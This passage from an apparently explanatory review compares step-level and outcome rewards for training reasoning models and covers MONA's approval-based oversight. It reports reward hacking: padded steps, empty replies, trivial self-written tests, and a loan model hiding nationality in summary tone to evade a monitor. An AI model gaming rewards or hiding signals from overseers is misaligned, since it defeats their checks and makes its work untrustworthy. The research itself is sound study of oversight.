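Alibaba's Qwen team built *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) to test steps directly. Mathematicians with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest mistake, if any, in 3,400 solutions by language models. This was hard even for them, and although they could consult reference solutions, the team discarded about 30% of the cases, mostly because annotators couldn't agree.

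On hard problems, solutions with right answers often contained mistakes. The share with a flawed step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on a set of olympiad problems and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a still harder collection. Answer labels are therefore least informative about reasoning on the hardest problems, where developers would most want step labels and people find them hardest to provide.

ProcessBench scores a model by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels got 31.5 out of 100, and one that the Qwen team trained on the human labels in PRM800K got 56.5. General-purpose models that were asked to find the mistake did better, though they had no special training as scorers. GPT-4o got 61.9, and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before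 answering, got 87.9.

A month later, the same team reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) that its first models for scoring steps had done worse than majority voting, which needs no scorer. The team had trained them on solutions to about 500,000 problems, labeled by the Math-Shepherd method. Choosing from eight attempts, these scorers picked right answers 64.4% to 65.5% of the time, averaged over seven benchmarks, while majority voting got 66.2%. A scorer trained on PRM800K got 64.9%.

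They also found that best-of-n is a poor test of how well a scorer judges steps, because it gives full credit for picking a solution with a right answer even if its steps are wrong. In one comparison, a scorer trained on automatic labels beat the PRM800K scorer by one point at picking answers but trailed it by 16 points on ProcessBench. Several published step scorers had drifted toward judging answers instead of steps. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave the last step the lowest score, though that step normally just states the answer.

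To fix this, they had a second language model read each solution, and kept only the cases where it and the sampled continuations agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data. The improved scorers beat voting in most of the tests, but the largest did only about as well as a Qwen outcome reward model of the same size. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Results can be compared only within a row, because the solvers and tests differ between rows.

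| Experiment | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues: MATH, best of 1,860 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| Wang and colleagues: MATH, best of 256, LLaMA2-70B as solver | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Wang and colleagues: MATH, best of 256, DeepSeek-67B as solver | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues: seven benchmarks, best of 8, 7B solver | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
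| Zhang and colleagues: seven benchmarks, best of 8, 72B solver | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues: six benchmarks, best of 64, 7B solver | 56.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 |

Step scoring's 5.8-point advantage from 2023 had mostly disappeared by 2025, at least against this outcome scorer. These rows compare scorers without matching their training data, as the smaller OpenAI experiment did, so they can't show that step labels had stopped helping. They do show that a good outcome scorer could choose solutions about as well. The step scorer was still far better at finding mistakes, scoring 78.3 on ProcessBench against 38.9 for the outcome scorer. For a developer who wants checkable reasoning, this improves oversight with roughly no loss in answer accuracy.

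Step scorers can also choose among candidate next steps while the model is still writing a solution. So far this has helped little. Zhang and colleagues got 66.6% this way, against 66.5% when they used the outcome scorer to choose among eight finished solutions. In early trials, Uesato and colleagues had found that choosing step by step raised the share of wrong answers by one or two percentage points.

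### Reasoning models and other subjects

Since late 2024, developers have trained models, mostly by rewarding right answers, to reason at great length, with false starts and corrections. Step scorers have worked poorly on this kind of reasoning. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the Qwen team's largest step scorer to pick among 8 to 64 solutions that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote to competition problems. The scorer often did worse than majority voting.

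The two reasoning models found mistakes on ProcessBench better than the best trained step scorer, scoring 83.5 and 83.7 against its 78.3, even though, according to Feng and colleagues, they had trained without step labels. The comparison somewhat favors the reasoning models, because they can reason at length before giving a verdict, while the trained scorer produces its scores directly. But when Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model on right answers alone, its ability to find mistakes rose along with its accuracy, often ahead of it. The reasoning models had more trouble judging their own work. Letting them rank their own solutions improved results, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions they approved were correct.

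The case for step scoring is even weaker outside mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four kinds of scorer under the same conditions and compared them on questions from 14 fields, including law and the natural sciences. Two scorers output numbers directly, one rating each step and the other rating the whole solution. The other two wrote a critique first, one judging each step and the other giving a single verdict. In mathematics, the direct step scorer beat the direct whole-solution scorer, as in earlier work. Across the 14 fields, those two performed about equally, the scorer that critiqued each step did worse, and the one that wrote a critique with a single verdict did best.

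Long solutions explain part of this. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good steps and rejects any solution with a rejected step, it accepts a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time but a sound 100-step solution only 13% of the time. Step scorers also tend to stop at the first mistake, so they penalize a model that makes an error, notices it and fixes it. A person would probably count the correction in the model's favor. The other cause is noisy labels. Step labels from experts in law or medicine are expensive, so this experiment used labels from a language model. Lee and colleagues showed that, in mathematics, the direct step scorer was especially sensitive to errors in its labels.

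The winning critic also scored the whole solution, not just the final answer. It is called an "outcome" critic because of the labels it was trained on, so its success is no evidence that solvers can do without readable steps.

Recent work tries to improve step labels or combine them with answer labels. *ScalePRM* (2025) found that a model labeling steps with the reference answer in view tends to approve flawed steps that lead to the right answer and reject sound steps that precede a wrong one. Having the model check each step several times without the answer, then taking a vote, gave a slightly better scorer (67.5 against 66.4 on ProcessBench). In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the scorer that did best at picking solutions to MATH problems learned from both step and answer labels, averaging 74.4%. Adding answer labels to an existing method raised its score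 from 72.1% to 73.4%.

Step scoring may be most useful for proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a scorer to read proofs in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. These labels cost less than an expert's time and don't depend on another model's grading, but they are available only for reasoning that a person or program can translate into Lean.

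## Experiments that train models on step rewards

Unlike best-of-n, training on step scores changes the solver, and a scorer that is good at picking solutions may still be bad for training a model to write them. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier attempts with automatically labeled step scorers gained only 1 to 2% over outcome reward models. Later experiments have produced larger gains, but they also show that this kind of training easily goes wrong.

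### How a step scorer becomes a target

In the basic training loop, the model writes several attempts at each problem and the scorer rates every step. For each step, the training algorithm adds up the scores from that step to the end of the attempt, then subtracts a value typical of other attempts at the same problem. The algorithm makes the step more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model then writes new attempts, and the loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

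A step scorer is a trained model, so it overrates some kinds of text. In best-of-n, this might lead it to choose a wrong answer over a right one on one problem. In training, the solver produces more of the overrated text with each round of attempts.

Take the egg problem again, with invented scores. The scorer gives each true statement 0.9 and a wrong subtraction 0.3.

| Attempt | Sum of scores | Average | Lowest |
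|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 17 = 79 (right) | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 17 = 89 (wrong) | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| The same wrong attempt, plus ten restatements such as "each tray holds 8 eggs" | 10.2 | 0.85 | 0.3 |

If training adds up the scores, the padded wrong attempt beats the right one by a wide margin, even with a bonus of 1 point for a right answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes models that learned to collect reward by repeating unnecessary steps, and proposes two fixes, "Clip" and "Delta". Clip subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.8, the restatements earn nothing and the wrong subtraction loses 0.5. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, so when the algorithm adds up the rewards from any step onward, the total is that step's own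 score.

Averaging the step scores doesn't solve the problem, since padding still raises the wrong attempt's average from 0.60 to 0.85. In one *ScalePRM* experiment, the average step score made up 40% of the reward and a verdict on the whole solution made up the other 60%. The reward and the number of steps rose together during training.

A model can also get a higher reward by no longer dividing its solution into steps. Software usually splits a solution into steps at blank lines, so a solution without blank lines counts as one step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened when the training algorithm subtracted the typical score once per step, which penalized longer solutions more. The model learned to write its entire solution as a single block, so the step scorer had no separate steps to score.

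Models can also exploit scorers that judge whole solutions, called outcome reward models. In another *ScalePRM* experiment, the model failed the problem it had been given, then wrote out a different, already solved problem and got full marks. The step scorers gave the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while training with an outcome reward model went smoothly until about training step 400 and then collapsed. A program that compares the final answer with a key is much harder to exploit, so *VeriGate* (2026) treats it as the reliable signal that step scores should supplement.

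### Adding up scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues blame much of this hacking on adding up the step scores. Best-of-n often ranks a solution by its lowest step score, because one bad step can ruin the whole solution. They argue that training should do the same. Their method, PURE, gives low scores much more weight before adding them up, so the total is close to the lowest score.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from a real training run, in which the model planned for three steps and then worked on the problem for six. The last two columns give the value the algorithm assigns to each step before subtracting the typical value. A positive value makes the step more likely.

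| Step | Scorer's rating | Value when scores are added | Value with extra weight on low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
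| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are simply added, training makes planning steps more likely and solving steps less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. One model trained this way answered a trigonometry question with seven steps, each under its own heading, about which identities to use and never calculated a value. When low scores get extra weight, training makes every step less likely, with the largest drop for the first step that the scorer rated as wrong.

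Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' set of human step labels, then used the scorer to train three small Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they added up the step scores, the run collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the main model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The table shows the results with PURE's weighting. The mixed version used step scores on every problem and answer checks on a tenth of them.

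| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer checks only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on human-labeled reasoning steps therefore did not reduce these models' accuracy compared with training on answers, and it reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. Most of the lead behind the mixed version's 53.3% average comes from one small competition test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions of that model average between 45% and 46%. The mixed version's lead on the other two starting models is spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

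These scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during training, and the runs that used step scores alone later got worse. In the main run, the model began to exploit the scorer around training step 270. It eventually gave empty answers or replies such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." The scorer rates each line using only the text up to that point, so it gives such a line a high score even though no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone and consider it unavoidable with scorers of this design. Checking answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to prevent it.

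Answer checks can fail as well. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in a run that combined them with answer checks. The model started writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed a few updates later, at training step 365. Giving those solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

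Solvers also learn to exploit scorers trained without human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares an unsupervised scorer with one trained on human labels. The solver trained with the human-labeled scorer drifted into empty or nonsensical replies, while the solver trained with the unsupervised scorer went substantially longer before it began to put its full solution into one step. When the researchers kept the PRM800K solutions but replaced the human labels with the unsupervised scorer's ratings, the empty replies disappeared, but the solver again put its full solution into one long step.

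### Why DeepSeek set step scorers aside

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale.
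- A learned scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek found that step scorers were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but didn't help large-scale training enough to justify the computing they used.

DeepSeek-R1 got its results with outcome rewards. The reward for a first version, R1-Zero, depended on whether the answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places. On the 2024 AIME, an American math competition with whole-number answers, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches, although the training didn't directly reward these habits.

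This is strong evidence that a developer can train a capable reasoning model without step rewards when a program can check the answers. It isn't evidence that step rewards would have produced a weaker model, because DeepSeek published no run that differed only in the reward. DeepSeek also wrote in its report that these failures don't show the approach can't work. Judging steps automatically has also become easier since then. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a checker with 4 billion parameters became good at finding mistakes after training on only 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong.

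DeepSeek's three reasons are also about how hard it is to build a good scorer. None of them implies that readable steps make a model less capable. The report does make that argument elsewhere. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it thought human patterns of reasoning might keep a model from discovering better ones. R1-Zero's success is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't test it. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek later lessened this fault, which slightly reduced performance.

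Model size may explain part of the disagreement between DeepSeek and the groups that report gains from step rewards. DeepSeek says that in its early trials, outcome rewards did not meaningfully improve AIME results for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but began to work well at 32 billion and above. Most of the experiments that favor step rewards used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Step rewards should help most on problems that a model rarely solves, and small models rarely solve hard problems. If that is the main reason for the gains, they should shrink as models improve, at least on problems of fixed difficulty.

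### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues reward each step according to how much it raises the chance of reaching the right answer, and add this step reward to the outcome reward. As the theory section explained, rewarding changes in the chance of success avoids the distortions caused by rewarding the chance itself.

If the extra reward is based on the solver's own chance of success, the solver learns nothing new from it, because standard training on outcomes already estimates the same quantity. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure the chance of success with a different model, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from each point. If the prover always succeeds or always fails, its success rate is the same after a good step as after a useless one.

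One simple prover is the solver itself, given several attempts and counted as successful if any of them is right. Suppose a step raises the solver's chance of success on a single attempt from 10% to 20%, for a reward of 0.10. With 4 attempts, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the reward is 0.25. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 96.6% to 99.9%, so the reward is about 0.03. In tests where the scores guided a search, 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32.

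Setlur and colleagues trained versions of Google's Gemma model with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Compared with training on outcomes alone, step rewards raised accuracy on MATH problems by more than 7 percentage points and needed about a sixth of the data to reach the same accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives more cautious figures, a gain of more than 6% and five to six times the data efficiency.) The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover even for the larger solver. Step rewards also left the solvers with more varied approaches. When the smaller solver had 64 or more attempts at a problem, reinforcement learning on outcomes alone made it less likely to find a right answer than before, while reinforcement learning with step rewards made it more likely.

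When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success after it, instead of for the change in that chance, the solver learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That line doesn't help, but it earned a high reward because a capable prover can succeed after almost any step. One model trained this way wrote the correct formula for the number of ways to choose 4 people from 25, then gave 104,005 instead of 12,650.

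### Step rewards derived from answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, get a reward for every token without any step labels. Their method, PRIME, uses two copies of the language model. One stays fixed as a reference. The other is the scorer, which trains on whether whole solutions are right. The reward for a token is

r = β × log(scorer's probability of the token / reference's probability of the token)

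where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. If the scorer gives a token a probability of 60% and the reference gives it 30%, the reward is about 0.035. Training pushes the total for a whole solution up if the answer was right and down if it was wrong, and each token's reward is its share of that total. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of scorer, reports that adding real step labels brought no further improvement.

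The scorer needs only answer labels, so Cui and colleagues could retrain it on the solver's newest attempts throughout training. This addresses DeepSeek's objection about the resources that retraining takes. A scorer trained beforehand and left unchanged started out accurate but got steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the solver changed.

After 240 training steps, a solver trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. The PRIME solver needed 40% as many training steps to reach the same training reward, though each step took more computation because the scorer had to be updated too. With three other training algorithms, PRIME added 1.7 to 3.6 points.

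PRIME's advantage over answer-only training looks smaller when the comparison uses other groups' models. Cheng and colleagues list the finished PRIME model at 48.9% on their five benchmarks. Their own answer-only model, built from the same Qwen base, scored 48.3%, and another group's scored 48.0%. The training methods differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that some of PRIME's lead came from comparing it with a weak baseline.

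Neither PRIME nor the progress reward measures whether a person can follow a step. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should not mainly measure correctness or relevance, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to the answer. Their reward favors text that a small model can continue from, which may make the reasoning somewhat easier to follow, but they tested only whether it led to right answers. PRIME's token rewards are further removed from human judgment, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) questions how well such rewards reflect the quality of individual steps. Both methods are evidence that more detailed feedback can make a model more capable, but they provide little evidence about how much capability it loses when people must be able to check its reasoning.

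### Grading whole proofs for rigor

Ten months after the R1 report, DeepSeek did train a reasoning model on a learned scorer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could write mathematical proofs, which can rarely be graded by checking a final answer. They trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems, and grade it 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. The verifier was trained on proofs graded by mathematicians and received more reward the closer its grade was to theirs.

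A verifier trained this way can give the right grade while listing problems that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the grade. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average score for the quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before.

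The model that writes proofs also assesses them. The proof's grade makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A worthless proof earns nothing if the model rates it perfect, but it can earn 0.24 if the model correctly explains why it fails. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

Shao and colleagues retrained the verifier as the proofs improved so that it would not become easy to fool. To label each new proof, they had the verifier examine it many times and used the meta-verifier to check any problems it reported. This process replaced human graders entirely in the last two rounds, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

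| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, 83.3% of points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved and part of another, 73.8% of points |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the verifier being right. Reaching those scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

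This is the clearest case of a very capable model trained with a reward for reasoning that others can check. But the verifier grades the finished proof as a whole, not each step or any private working that led to it, so the result concerns only checkable final solutions. The result also can't be used to measure how much capability is lost by making proofs checkable. A proof that nobody can check would score nothing in these competitions, so there is no less checkable version to compare with.

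Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, got a similar result with Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. After further training, their system wrote, checked and revised proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker or other tools. It scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, enough for a gold medal.

### Other 2026 results and what developers disclose

The best recent evidence for step rewards outside mathematics comes from data analysis, where an AI agent works through a table or dataset over several actions. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), an agent trained with step rewards scored 78.73% on the DABench benchmark and 64.84% on TableBench, beating the same kind of agent trained only on outcomes. The outcome-only agent's choices became less varied, and its reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps, while the step-rewarded agent kept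 exploring and improving. When the agents had three tries at each problem, only the step-rewarded agent solved more problems as training went on.

Recent methods for mathematics tend to use step scores to refine the outcome reward instead of replacing it. *PRPO* (2026) adjusts step scores to agree with the result of the whole attempt and reports consistent gains over training on outcomes alone. It also offers a partial mathematical argument for why training on step scores alone might collapse, which fits what Cheng and colleagues observed.

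Published information doesn't show whether any leading developer rewards individual steps when training its best general-purpose models. Cui and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the leading models relied mainly on outcome rewards that a program can check, and had not yet shown meaningful progress with step rewards. DeepSeek has reported training R1 with outcome rewards and DeepSeekMath-V2 with graded proofs. OpenAI released the PRM800K step labels but hasn't disclosed how it trained its reasoning models o1 and o3.

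## Experiments that split tasks into steps an overseer approves

The step scorers described so far usually judge each step together with everything the model wrote before it. Some researchers have instead split tasks into pieces that a person, or a model standing in for one, can judge separately. This makes each piece easier to check, but it can reduce capability, because a model working on one piece may lack information from the others, and an overseer may reject a good step because its value isn't obvious.

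### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured what a model loses when it works on the pieces separately. They gave a chat model from Anthropic, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. One question asked whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. The researchers compared three ways of reasoning:

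- In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model asks and answers subquestions in one continuous text. It writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, then answers yes.
- In factored decomposition, the model writes the subquestions, but answers each one in a fresh context that doesn't include the original question. It then answers the original question from the collected answers.

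The table also includes the model's results when it saw worked examples but answered without reasoning. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Decomposition, one context | Decomposition, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
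| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The last two rows show results from faithfulness tests of the kinds described earlier. The first test alters the reasoning, and a higher figure is better. The second plants a cue, in this case a suggestion from the user, and a lower figure is better because the researchers never saw the reasoning mention the suggestion.

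Splitting the question within one context lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the evidence on faithfulness was mixed. The model became more sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning but also more easily swayed by a user's suggestion. Using separate contexts gave the best result on both tests, probably because the model usually couldn't see the user's suggestion while it answered the subquestions. However, it lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary chain of thought, which had been only 6.3 points more accurate than answering directly, so the model kept just a third of the benefit of reasoning. On elementary science questions it lost the whole benefit, scoring 85.7% with separate contexts and 88.0% with no reasoning.

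Answering subquestions in isolation loses information because each one has to include everything needed to answer it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them instead of fixing them. A clear subquestion can also get an unhelpful answer. Suppose the original question is whether a person could lift a shoebox full of gold, and the subquestion is "How heavy is gold?" A model given only the subquestion might reply that gold is denser than lead, which is true but doesn't help. With the original question as well, it would give the weight per liter.

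The 4.2-point loss is for one 2023 model that was given only instructions and examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how the trade-off would change if developers trained a model to split questions well.

### Finding and repairing the step that fails

Separate steps also let a developer see which part of a system went wrong. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* made the general case for building systems this way. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tried it on Elicit, Ought's AI research assistant. One task was to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. Their program first looked for the most relevant section of the trial's paper, then asked a language model about that section.

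The researchers ran such programs on papers for which they already knew the right answers. When an answer was wrong, they checked the intermediate results to find the step that had failed. If the program had chosen the wrong section, they worked on the search. If it had misread the right section, they might split the question further, for instance by listing the paper's experiments and asking about each one. Then they ran the program again.

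On papers they had set aside for testing, the repaired programs did much better than simpler ones with fewer steps:

| Task | Simpler program | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a medical trial | 25% | 65% |
| Judging how well participants kept to a treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Checkable steps raised accuracy here by 17 to 40 points, but mostly by helping the model cope with long documents, which newer models handle far better on their own. Reppert and colleagues expected the advantage to be temporary. They predicted that training on outcomes would eventually perform far better unless people developed better tools for building systems out of steps.

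The developers could also see the right answers while they made repairs, so they could keep a change because it improved the final answers, whether or not the step looked sensible. The experiment therefore shows that visible steps help people debug a system, but not how well a system would do if people had to judge its steps without knowing the results.

### Rewarding actions for their expected value

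In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", in which the overseer judges each step without considering its results. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI takes an early action that sets up a later one to collect reward the AI doesn't deserve.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. MONA credits an action only with

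immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training is short-sighted, because later rewards never count toward earlier actions. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

The overseer has to make this estimate without using the action's actual consequences. That rules out many of the step rewards that raised accuracy in mathematics. Math-Shepherd's labels and the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues both come from letting a model finish the problem and checking the answer. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on letting a fixed model finish the task, reward hacking returned.

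One of their experiments used invented loan applications. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to summarize each application without giving the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it after reading only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the correct decision only 70% of the time. The model gained 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. A second model deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

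A model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that uses it can average 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a nearly perfect score, with almost no penalties for the summaries. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, the applicant earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The summary for the Welsh version praised a low debt-to-income ratio, and the one for the English version warned that little money was left over.

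The model trained with MONA got about 70% of the decisions right, roughly the best possible score without using nationality. It lost about 0.6 points per decision, all of which depended on nationality, and kept essentially all the performance its designers wanted. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions stayed the same, while the other model's score fell sharply. Both models had trained on the same rewards, but under MONA a correct decision earned the earlier summary no credit, so hiding a signal there had no benefit.

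In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Given a sorting problem, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on tests withheld by the researchers, so by that measure MONA improved capability compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

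These results don't settle how much capability AI systems lose in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks so that cheating would earn extra reward. Neither task included an honest strategy that worked well but that an overseer wouldn't recognize. A reader of *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the method, asked for tests on tasks that didn't reward cheating. The reply was that the team would like to see them too but had moved on to other work.

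### Whether approval limits a system to what its overseer understands

The main objection predates the paper and comes from Steven Byrnes (2023), who criticized an earlier, informal version of the idea in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Byrnes argues that if training rewards only approval, the overseer must rank a good step above every useless one that looks just as reasonable, not just confirm that the good step is reasonable.

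Suppose an AI system has spent three weeks tracing a fault in a bank's payment software and now proposes comparing the clocks on two servers. This may be the right check, given everything the system has seen. But it looks like any other routine check to an overseer who hasn't followed the work, so training wouldn't favor it. The overseer could study the three weeks of work first, but then overseeing the job might take almost as long as doing it.

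Byrnes expects particular trouble with steps that gather information. An experiment's usefulness depends on what the system doesn't yet know, which the overseer can't observe directly. The system could earn approval by claiming to be unsure about something it had already worked out.

Some steps are also good for reasons that nobody else understands. In a 2016 match, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using the method on early 2025 systems because developers could probably still detect and fix most reward hacking.

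The disagreement is therefore about how much capability is lost. Byrnes thinks the loss could be large enough to stop an advanced system from achieving anything important, though the models of 2023 may lose nothing or even gain capability. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as human brains do, and allows that the argument may not apply to language models and that good counterarguments may exist.

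### Replies to the objection

People can often recognize a good idea they wouldn't have thought of, so approval doesn't have to limit a system to its overseer's level. The invented figures below illustrate this, with the approval for each step set to the overseer's own chance of finishing the task from there.

| Possible next step | Overseer's chance of success from there | Chance for a system trained on outcomes |
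|---|---|---|
| A: what the overseer would have done | 50% | 60% |
| B: an option the overseer hadn't considered | 70% | 80% |
| C: the start of a method only the system understands | 20% | 95% |

A system that imitates the overseer chooses A, while one trained with MONA chooses B and so does better than the overseer. The MONA system doesn't choose C, the best option, because the overseer wouldn't know how to continue from there.

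Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA system does at least as well as the overseer when approval works this way, and as well as any possible system when approval reflects how the best possible system would continue. Both proofs assume that the approval figures are exactly right. Byrnes mainly questions that assumption, since an overseer who lacks context may put B at 40% and reject it.

Overseers could make better estimates if they asked the system to explain each step, spent weeks on research, or had AI assistants argue for and against a proposal. A reply under the blog post adds that overseers can see the earlier steps, and that in computer work it seems safe to also show them the immediate result of each action. If the overseer approves a wrong click while the system is booking a restaurant table, the next approved step can be to go back, so the system might be inefficient but wouldn't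 be useless.

Explanations meant to help the overseer also give the system another way to mislead them, and arguments between AI assistants can be obfuscated as described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues also consider letting a prediction market set the approval. But in the loan task, traders might notice the hidden signal about nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating.

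A developer could also loosen the rule and credit each action with the rewards from the next few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in Camera Dropbox, a simulated 4×4 grid where the system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, but a system that first blocks the camera's view can push in two boxes and earn 2 points instead of 1. Looking more steps ahead tended to improve performance but also made cheating more common. Even with quite inaccurate approval, some settings gave good performance and no cheating. Outside a simulation, though, a developer wouldn't know in advance how many steps ahead were safe.

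### Tests with a less capable overseer

The original experiments show little about how far a system can surpass its overseer. In the loan task, the system improved during training although the model judging its summaries was no more capable than the system had been at the start, but much of what the system learned came from being told which decisions were correct. In the programming task, the researchers had instructed the system to act like a bad programmer, so the overseer was stronger. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended.

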